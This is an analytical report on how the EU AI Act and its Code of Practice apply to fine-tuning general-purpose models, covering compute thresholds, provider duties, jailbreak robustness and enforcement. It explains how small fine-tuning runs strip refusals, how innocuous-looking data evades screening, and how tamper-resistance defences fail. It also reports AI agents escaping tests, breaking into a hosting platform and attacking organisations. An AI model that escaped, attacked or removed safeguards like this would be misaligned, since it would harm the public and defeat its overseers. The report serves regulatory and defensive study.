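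The Act does not make clear whether fine-tuning can make B a provider. Article 25 covers companies that modify high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. Under Recital 109, the obligations of providers after fine-tuning "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning", but the recital does not make clear which company it means. Hacker and Holweg reject the reading that it means only the original provider, partly because that company often does not know that anyone has fine-tuned its model. They also argue that if modifiers could never become providers, nobody would have to assess a model with systemic risk after an organisation trained it on hate speech.

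The Commission agrees that modifiers can become providers, but only if their changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

If B cannot be expected to know how much compute P used and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22. These fallbacks are often stricter than the main rule. If P used 5×10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.7×10^25, which is five times the fallback. A company planning a very large training run therefore has good reason to ask the original provider for the figure.

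In April 2025, the Commission's AI Office published an earlier draft with fixed thresholds for consultation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the draft's thresholds for companies that modify a model as 3×10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and 3×10^24 for those with systemic risk. The Commission switched to a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. Ten thousand documents need about 100 times as much compute on a model with 200 billion weights as on one with 2 billion, so a company modifying the larger model would reach a fixed threshold with much less data.

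The April draft also covered modifiers whose training pushed a model's total past 10^25 FLOP, but the July rules for modifiers dropped this condition. Suppose the original training took 9×10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 1.5×10^24. The total exceeds 10^25, but the modifier has used a sixth of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold. Hacker and Holweg had supported the dropped condition because it prevented companies from avoiding the stricter duties by dividing the training among themselves.

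### How far B is from the threshold

For many large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The factor of 6 covers the arithmetic needed to process each token and work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose P's model has 200 billion weights and B trains it three times over on 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. That makes 30 million training tokens, so B uses about 6 × (2×10^11) × (3×10^7) = 3.6×10^19 FLOP. A malicious customer's run of ten examples, with about 10,000 tokens in all, would use far less.

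| Training run or threshold | FLOP | Distance below the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|
| P's original training | 5×10^25 | – |
| One-third threshold | 1.7×10^25 | – |
| Fallback if B cannot know or estimate P's figure | 3.3×10^24 | 5 times |
| B's 10,000 documents, three passes | 3.6×10^19 | about 460,000 times |
| Ten examples, 10,000 tokens in all | 1.2×10^16 | about 1.4 billion times |

No plausible error in these estimates would change the result. The Commission allows a margin of 30% either way. If B had used a model to write private training data, the compute for that would count too, including for any answers B discarded, but the total would still be far below the threshold. B would need about 4.6 billion documents of the same length to reach it.

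Orrick says the guidelines do not settle whether a modifier must add up successive training runs, and advises companies to keep a running total. This advice is sensible for a company that repeatedly trains a model on large amounts of raw text, but B could repeat its run every week for almost 9,000 years before the total mattered.

### Why the Commission set the threshold so high

When the European Commission published the guidelines, it expected few modifications to cross the threshold and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. In an FAQ on the guidelines, it explains that it wanted most developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. If every fine-tuning job created a new provider, thousands of small companies would have to document models that differ only slightly from ones P has already documented.

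The guidelines also link the threshold to the duties it triggers. A training run of this size will probably change a model enough that authorities and customers need new documentation, and it will have used enough data to justify a copyright policy and a public summary of that data. The Commission adds that the provider of an original model with systemic risk "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change that risk.

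The amount of compute used in new training is a reasonable guide to how much a model may have learned from it, but a poor guide to how much of the model's safety training remains. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists as one weakness of compute thresholds that they miss small training runs that remove safeguards. Developers can also avoid a threshold by keeping their compute just below it.

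### What a modifier owes once it is a provider

If B did cross the threshold, its duties would depend on what kind of model P had made. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission limits B's duties to its own changes, in line with recital 109. B would have to document the fine-tuning for the authorities and for companies that build on the tuned model. It would also have to adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If B had no office in the EU, it would need a representative there. None of these duties would require B to keep the model's refusals intact.

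At 5×10^25 FLOP, P's model probably falls in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission would presume that B's version does too. B would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, and would also have to assess and reduce systemic risk. CMS describes a modifier's duties as limited to the modification, whether or not the model is in the systemic-risk class. The Commission applies this limit to the duties on documentation, copyright and the data summary, but states no such limit for the systemic-risk duties.

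Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers three weeks later, according to Mätzler (2026) in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Control of the weights

The one-third rule applies only if someone other than P changed the model, and it may be unclear who did when B uses a fine-tuning service. B chooses the documents and orders the job, but the service runs it and keeps the result. The Commission says in a footnote that this must be assessed case by case, and that who controls the weights may be an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes through an API.

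If B tunes the model through P's own service, P holds the tuned weights, so the footnote suggests that P may be the one modifying the model. B's tuned copy would then be part of the original model's lifecycle, and P's continuing duties would cover it no matter how little compute the tuning used. P would therefore have a strong reason to test each tuned copy before releasing it.

C's service is harder to classify. C holds the weights, but B decides what to train on and sells the product. The footnote could make C the modifier. However, when one company has another develop a model for it and then places that model on the market, the Commission treats the first company as the provider. By that logic, B would be the modifier and C its contractor. This seems the better reading because C has no say in what the assistant is for.

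When B downloads the weights and tunes them on its own machines, it clearly controls the weights. B is then the modifier, and the size of its tuning run determines whether it is likely to be a provider as well.

### Small runs that strip safeguards

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals but falls far below the threshold. It is unclear whether such a run could still count as a "significant change" in systemic risk.

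The guidelines' wording suggests that it could. The Commission lists systemic risk separately from generality and capabilities, and it uses compute only as an indication. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health and safety that can spread at scale. If P's model contains enough information to help someone make a biological weapon, a version that gives this help on request is more dangerous to the public than one that refuses. Orrick also reads the guidelines as leaving room for criteria other than compute.

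In its FAQ, however, the European Commission states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The AI Office assumed in its April 2025 draft that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly, although researchers had published the ten-example result more than a year earlier.

There is also a legal argument against counting lost safeguards, but it is weaker than it looks. The Act ties systemic risk to a model's high-impact capabilities, and stripping safeguards mostly exposes capabilities the model already had. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk class. If adding safeguards does not remove a model's systemic risk, removing them arguably does not create any. However, the test for modifiers concerns how much the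 risk has changed, not whether it exists. The Act also requires providers to reduce systemic risk, partly through safeguards, which would make little sense if safeguards had no effect on it.

A test based on lost safeguards would also be hard on careful companies. Identical fine-tuning runs can differ by chance in how much they weaken refusals, so B could become the provider of a model with systemic risk despite taking care, and would find out only if it ran the right tests.

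Someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from a model with systemic risk and then sells it probably meets the Commission's wording for a provider, but B probably does not become a provider by eroding them accidentally. The Commission cannot be counted on to enforce the rule in either case while its FAQ gives compute as the deciding factor. Someone who strips a model's safeguards for private use is not a provider, because they have not placed anything on the market.

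Hacker and Holweg want the law to cover small but dangerous changes explicitly. They would keep the one-third threshold and add a "consequence scan", a structured check for major new risks. A modifier who exceeded the threshold or failed the scan would become a provider. In their examples, the scan's result depends largely on the training data. Carefully chosen industrial data would usually pass, while hate speech would not. The scan would therefore identify a customer who trains on harmful examples, but it could miss B, whose documents are harmless, unless it included tests of the tuned model.

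In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the two models' capabilities or their answers to the same questions. This could reveal lost refusals if the questions included harmful requests. But they find no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one, and leave the choice of threshold to policymakers. Making the comparison would also take B much more work than multiplying three numbers.

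### Responsibility for changes below the threshold

B will almost certainly stay below the threshold, and neither the Act nor the guidelines state who is then responsible for B's changes to the model. Orrick infers that P remains responsible. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that some modified models are unregulated, because the Act does not clearly define "model". B would still have duties as the provider of an AI system. For example, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that moving a system into a high-risk use can bring new obligations.

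The Commission's reasoning about large modifications supports Orrick. The Commission gives systemic-risk duties to modifiers above the threshold partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such large changes. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, although the Commission does not say so explicitly. Studies published since 2023 have shown that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so P can hardly call that effect unforeseeable.

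P can foresee the general problem much more easily than it can predict what will happen to B's copy. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that limits in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. P therefore cannot honestly promise that every tuned copy will keep its refusals. But it can assess its original model on the assumption that some customers will weaken or remove the safety training, and use the result to decide who may fine-tune the model and on what terms.

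P also needs to know what its customers have changed, and the Act does not require them to tell it. Orrick recommends that P's contracts require customers to report fine-tuning, give P a right to audit, and restrict the kinds of changes customers may make. Such terms are riskier for a company that publishes its weights, because it can lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models, although the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Those exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk, such as P's, so P has no exemption to lose by restricting fine-tuning in its licence.

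## What the EU requires of the original model provider

P must document its model. Because the model probably has systemic risk, P must also test it against attack and reduce the dangers it finds. This additional duty covers fewer jailbreaks than one might expect.

### Two levels of duty

Article 53 of the Act applies to every general-purpose model. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists its requirements: technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training data. A provider could meet these requirements with a model that never refuses a request, as long as the documents described it accurately.

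Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sums them up as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model as a malicious user would.

| Duty | Every general-purpose model | Models with systemic risk |
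|---|---|---|
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption | Yes |
| Document the model for the AI Office | Yes, with the same exemption | Yes, including the adversarial testing |
| Adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model adversarially | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk | No | Yes |
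| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model from theft | No | Yes |

The term "systemic risk" narrows Article 55 considerably. The EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice sets out how providers can comply. Its part on systemic risk, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories must look for other risks too, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale.

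If the trainee at D gets the legal assistant to explain how to hide a client's assets from a court, P has probably not breached Article 55, because a much weaker model could give the same advice and the harm is limited to one case. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning especially weakened protection against fraud and economic harm. Article 55 therefore does not require P to maintain most of the refusals that B is most likely to lose and that a law firm would most want to keep.

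### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55 does not state how much testing is enough or how well safeguards must work. The Code gives far more detail, but Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led the drafting of its safety chapter, state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. CSET overstates the effect of signing the Code when it describes a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a signatory complies. The Act reserves this presumption for providers that follow harmonised European standards, so the Commission could still find that P had broken the law while following the Code.

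Most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice, according to the European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025. Meta is the most prominent provider that has refused. It must still comply with Article 55 but has to show this in some other way, and the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

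According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline applies even if a product built on the model launches later. If B launches its assistant in late 2026 on a model from 2024, it may have to wait until August 2027 before it can insist on the documentation required by Article 53.

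### What signatories promise about jailbreaks

Measure 5.1 of the Code contains the promise closest to a robustness duty. Signatories must use safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking. P does not have to rely on refusals. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code also lists filtering the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, restricting access to vetted users, and giving other companies tools to reduce the risk.

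Signatories must take their release strategy into account, and this changes what P can count as a safeguard. If P offers the model only through its own service, it can count its classifiers and account checks. If C resells the model, P can count these only to the extent that C runs them. If P publishes the weights, anyone can train away the refusals and leave out the classifiers. Of the listed mitigations, filtering dangerous material out of the training data would probably survive best, since a model that never learned the material is less able to help with it.

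"Adversarial pressure" describes the malicious customer better than it describes B, which is only training a model on court judgments. But Appendix 3.3 also requires signatories to consider how likely their mitigations are to become more or less effective in future. It is well documented that harmless fine-tuning can weaken mitigations, so P would be wrong to test only deliberate attacks.

Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to decide before release whether each systemic risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people circumventing, deactivating or subverting the mitigations. If P's tests suggest that its safeguards only just keep a risk acceptable, P should not release the model in that form. Under Measure 4.2, P would have to strengthen the safeguards and assess the risk again, and restrict or withhold the model if necessary.

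Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor the model after release. Suggested methods include paying people who report weaknesses, watching public forums for signs of misuse, and collecting information about breaches of the terms of use. P must monitor the model inside its own products, such as a chatbot. No equally firm rule covers products like B's assistant, whose traffic P may never see if C resells the model.

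Signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to both the model's most capable version on the market and its version with the fewest safeguards. P must not retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These rules do not apply if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or safer.

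Appendix 3 sets the standard for the tests. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and fine-tuning is one of the techniques the appendix suggests. It treats 20 business days as suitable for most tests. Independent evaluators must take part unless the provider searches for qualified ones and finds none, or the model is similarly safe. Sending the model 330 plainly harmful requests, as the 2023 researchers did, would fall well short of this standard, because a real attacker would disguise the requests.

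### What "sufficiently robust" can mean without a number

The Code does not set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Its glossary defines "appropriate" measures as those suitable and necessary for their purpose, and the purpose of safety mitigations is to keep systemic risk acceptable. On this reading, P's safeguards are robust enough if the remaining risk is within the limit P has set, with the safety margin included.

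The obvious weakness is that P sets the limit. CSET points out that providers choose how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance, so they cannot easily relax the limit just before a launch. The limits must normally be measurable, but signatories define them mainly by what the model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. P does not have to measure the strength of its safeguards on a similar scale.

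However, P cannot simply choose a lenient limit and a weak filter, because the Code's recitals state that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, which the glossary places ahead of ordinary best practice. If other providers run classifiers that stop most known jailbreaks, P would struggle to defend relying on refusals alone. Comparing P with other providers is less useful when the whole industry's safeguards are weak.

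A success rate would also mean little without a limit on the attacker's effort. Suppose that P's refusals fail against 2% of disguised requests for dangerous help, and that its classifier misses 5% of the harmful answers. If the two fail independently, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 tries. For an attacker who makes k independent attempts, each succeeding with probability q, the chance of at least one success is:

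1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.001, an attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. Software can make 1,000 attempts in an afternoon, so whether the safeguards are adequate may depend on whether P suspends an account after twenty flagged requests.

If a customer's fine-tuning raises the failure rate of the refusals from 2% to 90% and leaves the classifier unchanged, each attempt has a 4.5% chance of success. Twenty attempts then give the attacker a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, so safeguards that P could reasonably call sufficient for its original model would not be sufficient for the tuned copy.

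Even these figures are probably optimistic, because wording that hides a harmful purpose from the model may also hide it from the classifier. Attackers also learn from failed attempts and share what works.

If the Code set a single number, providers would train their models to pass whichever test it used, and the number would soon be out of date. But without one, two providers with identical safeguards could reach opposite conclusions, and the AI Office would have to argue about their judgement instead of their results. A sensible compromise would be for P to specify its own test in advance: a set of dangerous tasks, a fixed amount of time for skilled attackers with access to fine-tuning, and the maximum number of tasks they may complete. The AI Office could then repeat the test.

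### What P could show about a model that customers can fine-tune

Before release, each signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the report must also describe foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. For P, these would include C letting customers switch off the classifiers, or an easy new way to get harmful training data past the fine-tuning service's checks.

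P cannot test every copy that customers make, and it probably does not have to. The Code's glossary treats versions fine-tuned for different purposes as versions of the same model, but it directs the risk assessment to the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. P could therefore remove the refusals itself and test that worst-case copy in place of thousands of customers' copies.

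| Evidence P could give | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a copy from which P has removed the refusals | The most dangerous help a customer could get from the weights | Whether the service's classifiers would stop that help |
| Attacks on the full service with the same copy behind the classifiers | How much protection is left after fine-tuning | Attacks that nobody has invented yet |
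| Trial fine-tuning jobs, both harmful and harmless, each repeated with several random seeds | How many harmful jobs get through, and how much harmless ones weaken refusals | The effect of data unlike the trial data |
| Contract terms that require C to keep filters and monitoring on | That someone must protect the copies P cannot see | Whether C does so |

The first test matters most. If the copy without refusals can't give help that reaches any of P's risk limits, fine-tuning doesn't invalidate P's case, however much it weakens ordinary refusals. If the copy can, P has to rely on safeguards outside the weights.

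That would be a serious problem if P wanted to publish the weights, since those safeguards would not go with them. P could filter the dangerous material out of its training data and train again, or keep the weights private. Measure 4.2 also mentions withdrawing or recalling a model, but that would not work for downloaded weights.

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its report if the model's capabilities or the ways people can use it change materially. If the change is deliberate, the signatory must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Suppose P launches its model in March without fine-tuning and offers fine-tuning in September. Customers can then alter a safeguard that the March report relied on, so P should probably complete a new assessment before September. Even without such a change, providers must usually update the reports on their most capable models at least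 every six months.

### What P has to tell B

B gets much less information than the AI Office. Article 53 of the Act requires the model provider to give companies that build on its model at least the information listed in Annex XII. The list includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the architecture and number of weights, the formats of inputs and outputs, the licence, the technical means for integrating the model, and information about the training data. This helps B build a product, and B can use the number of weights to calculate how much compute its fine-tuning will use. But the list does not include results from adversarial tests.

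The Act does require providers of models with systemic risk to include those results in the documentation they keep for the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this restriction because it limits outside scrutiny. B could therefore meet all its obligations under the Act and still not know which kinds of jailbreak work on P's model, how much refusals weaken after tuning on legal documents, or which of C's filters P's safety case depends on.

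P has good reason to keep a list of working jailbreaks private, because it would help attackers and B does not need it. B needs the model's refusal rate for each kind of harmful request, results from trial fine-tuning on ordinary data, and advice on settings such as the learning rate, none of which would help an attacker much.

B can argue that Article 53 already entitles it to some of this information. The article's stated aim is to give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and refusals that disappear after ordinary fine-tuning are an important limitation. Signatories of the Code's transparency chapter also agree to answer justified requests for more information, normally within 14 days. B's argument is reasonable but untested, and P may withhold trade secrets, so if B needs the figures, it should ask for them in the contract.

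If P's documentation is inadequate, B can complain to the AI Office, which Mätzler reports has opened a channel for companies that build on other providers' models. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, these companies can use the channel to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, including poor technical documentation. If the Commission opens proceedings because of such a complaint, it must hear B's views before closing them. B's position is weaker if the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, because P then owes B no documentation under Article 53.

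### Enforcement since August 2026

Besides imposing fines, the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Commission can also fine a provider for giving inaccurate information or refusing access. The AI Office still prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these are not enough.

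The power to evaluate models matters most for jailbreaks, because it lets the AI Office test P's claims itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the model's weights and for the same access as the provider's employees. With the weights, they could fine-tune P's model themselves and see how long its refusals last. The Commission can require P to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for P to prepare the model for particular tests.

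The Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious harm. Before imposing a fine, it gives the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Many of the questions concerned copyright. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

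In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU's safety questions to AI developers covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outside safety recommendations, and monitoring after release. She did not mention jailbreaks or fine-tuning, though answers about evaluators and monitoring could provide relevant evidence. The Commission sent no safety questions to some leading developers because it was already in close contact with them.

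Later enforcement has concentrated on AI agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission sent both companies further requests. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

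Formal proceedings against both companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Any case may depend on whether the Act applies to models still being tested, since it exempts research. In both incidents the models acted during the companies' own tests, without an outside user tricking them, so even a fine might reveal little about how well safeguards must withstand jailbreaks.

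The AI Office may also lack the staff to check evidence like P's in detail. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its new powers took effect. Repeating P's attacks on a worst-case copy would take a skilled team several weeks for one model, and P may update that model twice a year. Uuk describes an open letter from several civil-society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament asking the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their evaluation results.

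## Checking a fine-tuned model before and after release

P's worst-case tests may satisfy the AI Office, but they do not show whether B's legal assistant still refuses harmful requests. Only a company that can run the tuned copy can check that. If B uses a fine-tuning service, the service and B can share the checks as follows.

| Step | Who can do it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vet the customer | The service | Delay, and some honest small customers give up |
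| Screen the training data | The service with software; B by reading | Another company's software reads confidential documents; false alarms |
| Add safety examples or limit the training | The service for the settings it controls; B for its data and the other settings | Possibly weaker legal answers, and refusals of legitimate questions |
| Test the tuned copy against the original | The service and B | Computing, and people's time to read answers |
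| Decide on release | The service can block; B can decide not to launch | A late product, or none |
| Keep classifiers running | The service | Some good answers blocked by mistake |
| Withdraw the copy | The service or B | Clients lose the tuned assistant |

With downloaded weights, B has to do all of this itself, and nobody can vet B or block its release.

### Which models customers can still fine-tune

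OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and even existing customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both, and customers' tuned copies of these models will stop working too. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. The closure could reduce the risk for products that switch to this untuned model, because its safety training will be intact, but raise it for products that still need a tuned model, because their builders may turn to downloaded weights, where nobody else checks the result.

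Microsoft has kept more of its service open. In February 2026 it extended tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers, according to davevoutila's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026) on the company's blog. Microsoft (2026) also offers approved customers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, in which the model generates several answers to each prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and training favours higher-scoring answers. GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model, since OpenAI retires it from its own API on 11 December 2026.

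Google still lets customers tune fairly recent models. Google Cloud offers supervised tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning. The sample code in its *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. Access may depend on the model. In June 2026 a customer, Dev_Team1, asked Google in *Allowlist request* for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which the customer understood Google still restricted.

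Customers can also pay a cloud platform to tune models whose weights are public. Google Cloud offers this for Llama 3.1 and other models, and Microsoft offers it for models from Mistral. These models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, but if one service turns a customer away, the customer can download the same weights and tune them elsewhere.

### Vetting the customer and screening the data

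Vetting is probably the step that hinders a malicious customer most. A harmful tuning run can cost less than a dollar, whereas setting up a company that can pass identity and business checks takes weeks and leaves records. But vetting doesn't detect carelessness, and B would pass easily. It also favours large customers. Dev_Team1 had its training data ready but was told on Google's forum to contact a sales representative, if it had one.

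The service can screen B's documents before training starts. Azure checks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. These categories are a poor fit for a legal assistant. A judgment in an assault case may fail the screen because it describes violence in detail. A letter explaining how to hide a client's assets would fit none of the four categories. Customers cannot adjust the thresholds. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails at this stage, so a false alarm would delay B without adding to its bill.

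OpenAI's customers have also complained about false alarms. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer says that a rejected training file was clean and that they could find no explanation of what had triggered the block. Another customer in the same thread says they prepared a dataset carefully and had it blocked a month later. These complaints show that a customer may not be able to learn what to fix, but they don't show how often the screen is wrong, because nobody outside can check the files.

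Screening also exposes B's letters of advice to another company's software. Microsoft limits this exposure by running the evaluation in a private workspace in the customer's region, and it does not store the training data for that purpose. Before uploading the letters, B should still check that its agreements with the clients in them allow it, and should remove the clients' names.

Even a perfect screen would let through harmless data that can weaken refusals. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) adds that a deliberate attacker may use a dataset that looks completely innocuous. In both cases, the screen checks the examples, usually one at a time, while the harm comes from their combined effect on the weights. A stricter threshold would mostly reject more of B's judgments.

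Reinforcement fine-tuning makes screening even harder, because the customer supplies prompts and a scoring rule instead of finished answers. Google Cloud lets customers combine up to 16 scoring functions, including their own code. A service that screened only the prompts would miss the scoring functions, which determine what the model learns.

### Protecting refusals during training

The simplest way to protect refusals is to mix safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals, into B's data. Training then reduces

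L = L_task + λ × L_safety

where L_task measures how badly the model predicts B's legal answers, L_safety measures how badly it predicts the refusals, and λ sets how much the refusals count. If λ is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. If λ is very large, the model may learn to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request.

That matters for a law firm because D's lawyers have to ask how money laundering works to defend a client accused of it, and an assistant that refuses to answer can't help them. B should therefore add difficult but legitimate questions with full answers alongside the refusals, and test for unnecessary refusals afterwards.

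Either the service or B can add the examples. The service probably has better ones, because P knows which requests its original model handles badly, and it can add them to every customer's job without requiring customers to be safety experts. B, however, knows what a legitimate legal question looks like. The number of examples need not be large, since Guo and colleagues restored one model's refusals with ten, though they were repairing accidental damage from harmless data rather than a deliberate attack.

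The service can also limit how far training moves the weights by using a lower learning rate, fewer passes through the data, or LoRA. In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed a more targeted limit, which restrains changes to the first few tokens of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect. Any of these limits may leave the assistant worse at law, so B would want to measure that loss before accepting them.

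None of them is reliable if training goes on long enough. In Guo and colleagues' tests, LoRA's protection weakened as the amount of training data grew. Google Cloud lets customers resume training from an already tuned model. A limit on each job would achieve little if B could run twenty jobs in a row, so a service has to count the total training a copy has received and repeat the tests after every round.

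### When the customer takes the weights away

Some services keep the tuned weights, and others give them to the customer. Microsoft runs the models tuned for its serverless service, and customers can send them requests but cannot download them. If B could download the weights, the test before release would be the service's last chance to act.

Researchers have tried to build protection into a model's weights so that it resists harmful fine-tuning even on the attacker's own machines. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen such defences and found two broad strategies. One tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and the other lets it learn but makes harmful training ruin its general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

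Several of the defences rehearse an attack while the provider is training the model. If θ stands for the model's weights, the provider reduces

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

Here L_align keeps the model safe and useful, θ′ is the weights after a short simulated attack, and R is a penalty that is large if the attack worked. The weakness is that the provider can practically simulate only a short attack, perhaps a single update, so the penalty doesn't measure what happens after a thousand more.

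Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They trained each defended model at three learning rates, making three passes over 9,000 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, for a total of 72 runs. They then used a separate model to score the answers to 1,000 other harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how useful they were to someone seeking to cause harm, and used 600 general questions to check whether the trained model was still capable.

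All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at the start, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended version at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference. Results for the other models varied more.

| Model and defence, highest learning rate | Harmfulness, start → end | General ability, start → end |
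|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| Zephyr-7B, CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| Qwen3-8B, VAA | ended at 0.241 after a peak of 0.363 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| Zephyr-7B, VAA | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activity while training it to refuse, and CTRAP is meant to make harmful training ruin the model. CTRAP did reduce Zephyr's ability somewhat, but it left an attacker with a model that was both harmful and fairly capable. VAA trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights, and this defense held on Zephyr throughout. However, the defended Zephyr started with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one, so few customers would choose it.

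Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, with one harmful dataset, and left nine of the fifteen defences untested, so I would not read their results as proof that durable protection is impossible. A longer attack might also have broken VAA on Zephyr. A test that stopped after a few hundred updates could have made most of these defences look sound, and an attacker who holds the weights can always keep training. If P's licence or sales material describes a published model as resistant to tampering, a buyer should ask how much training P tested it against.

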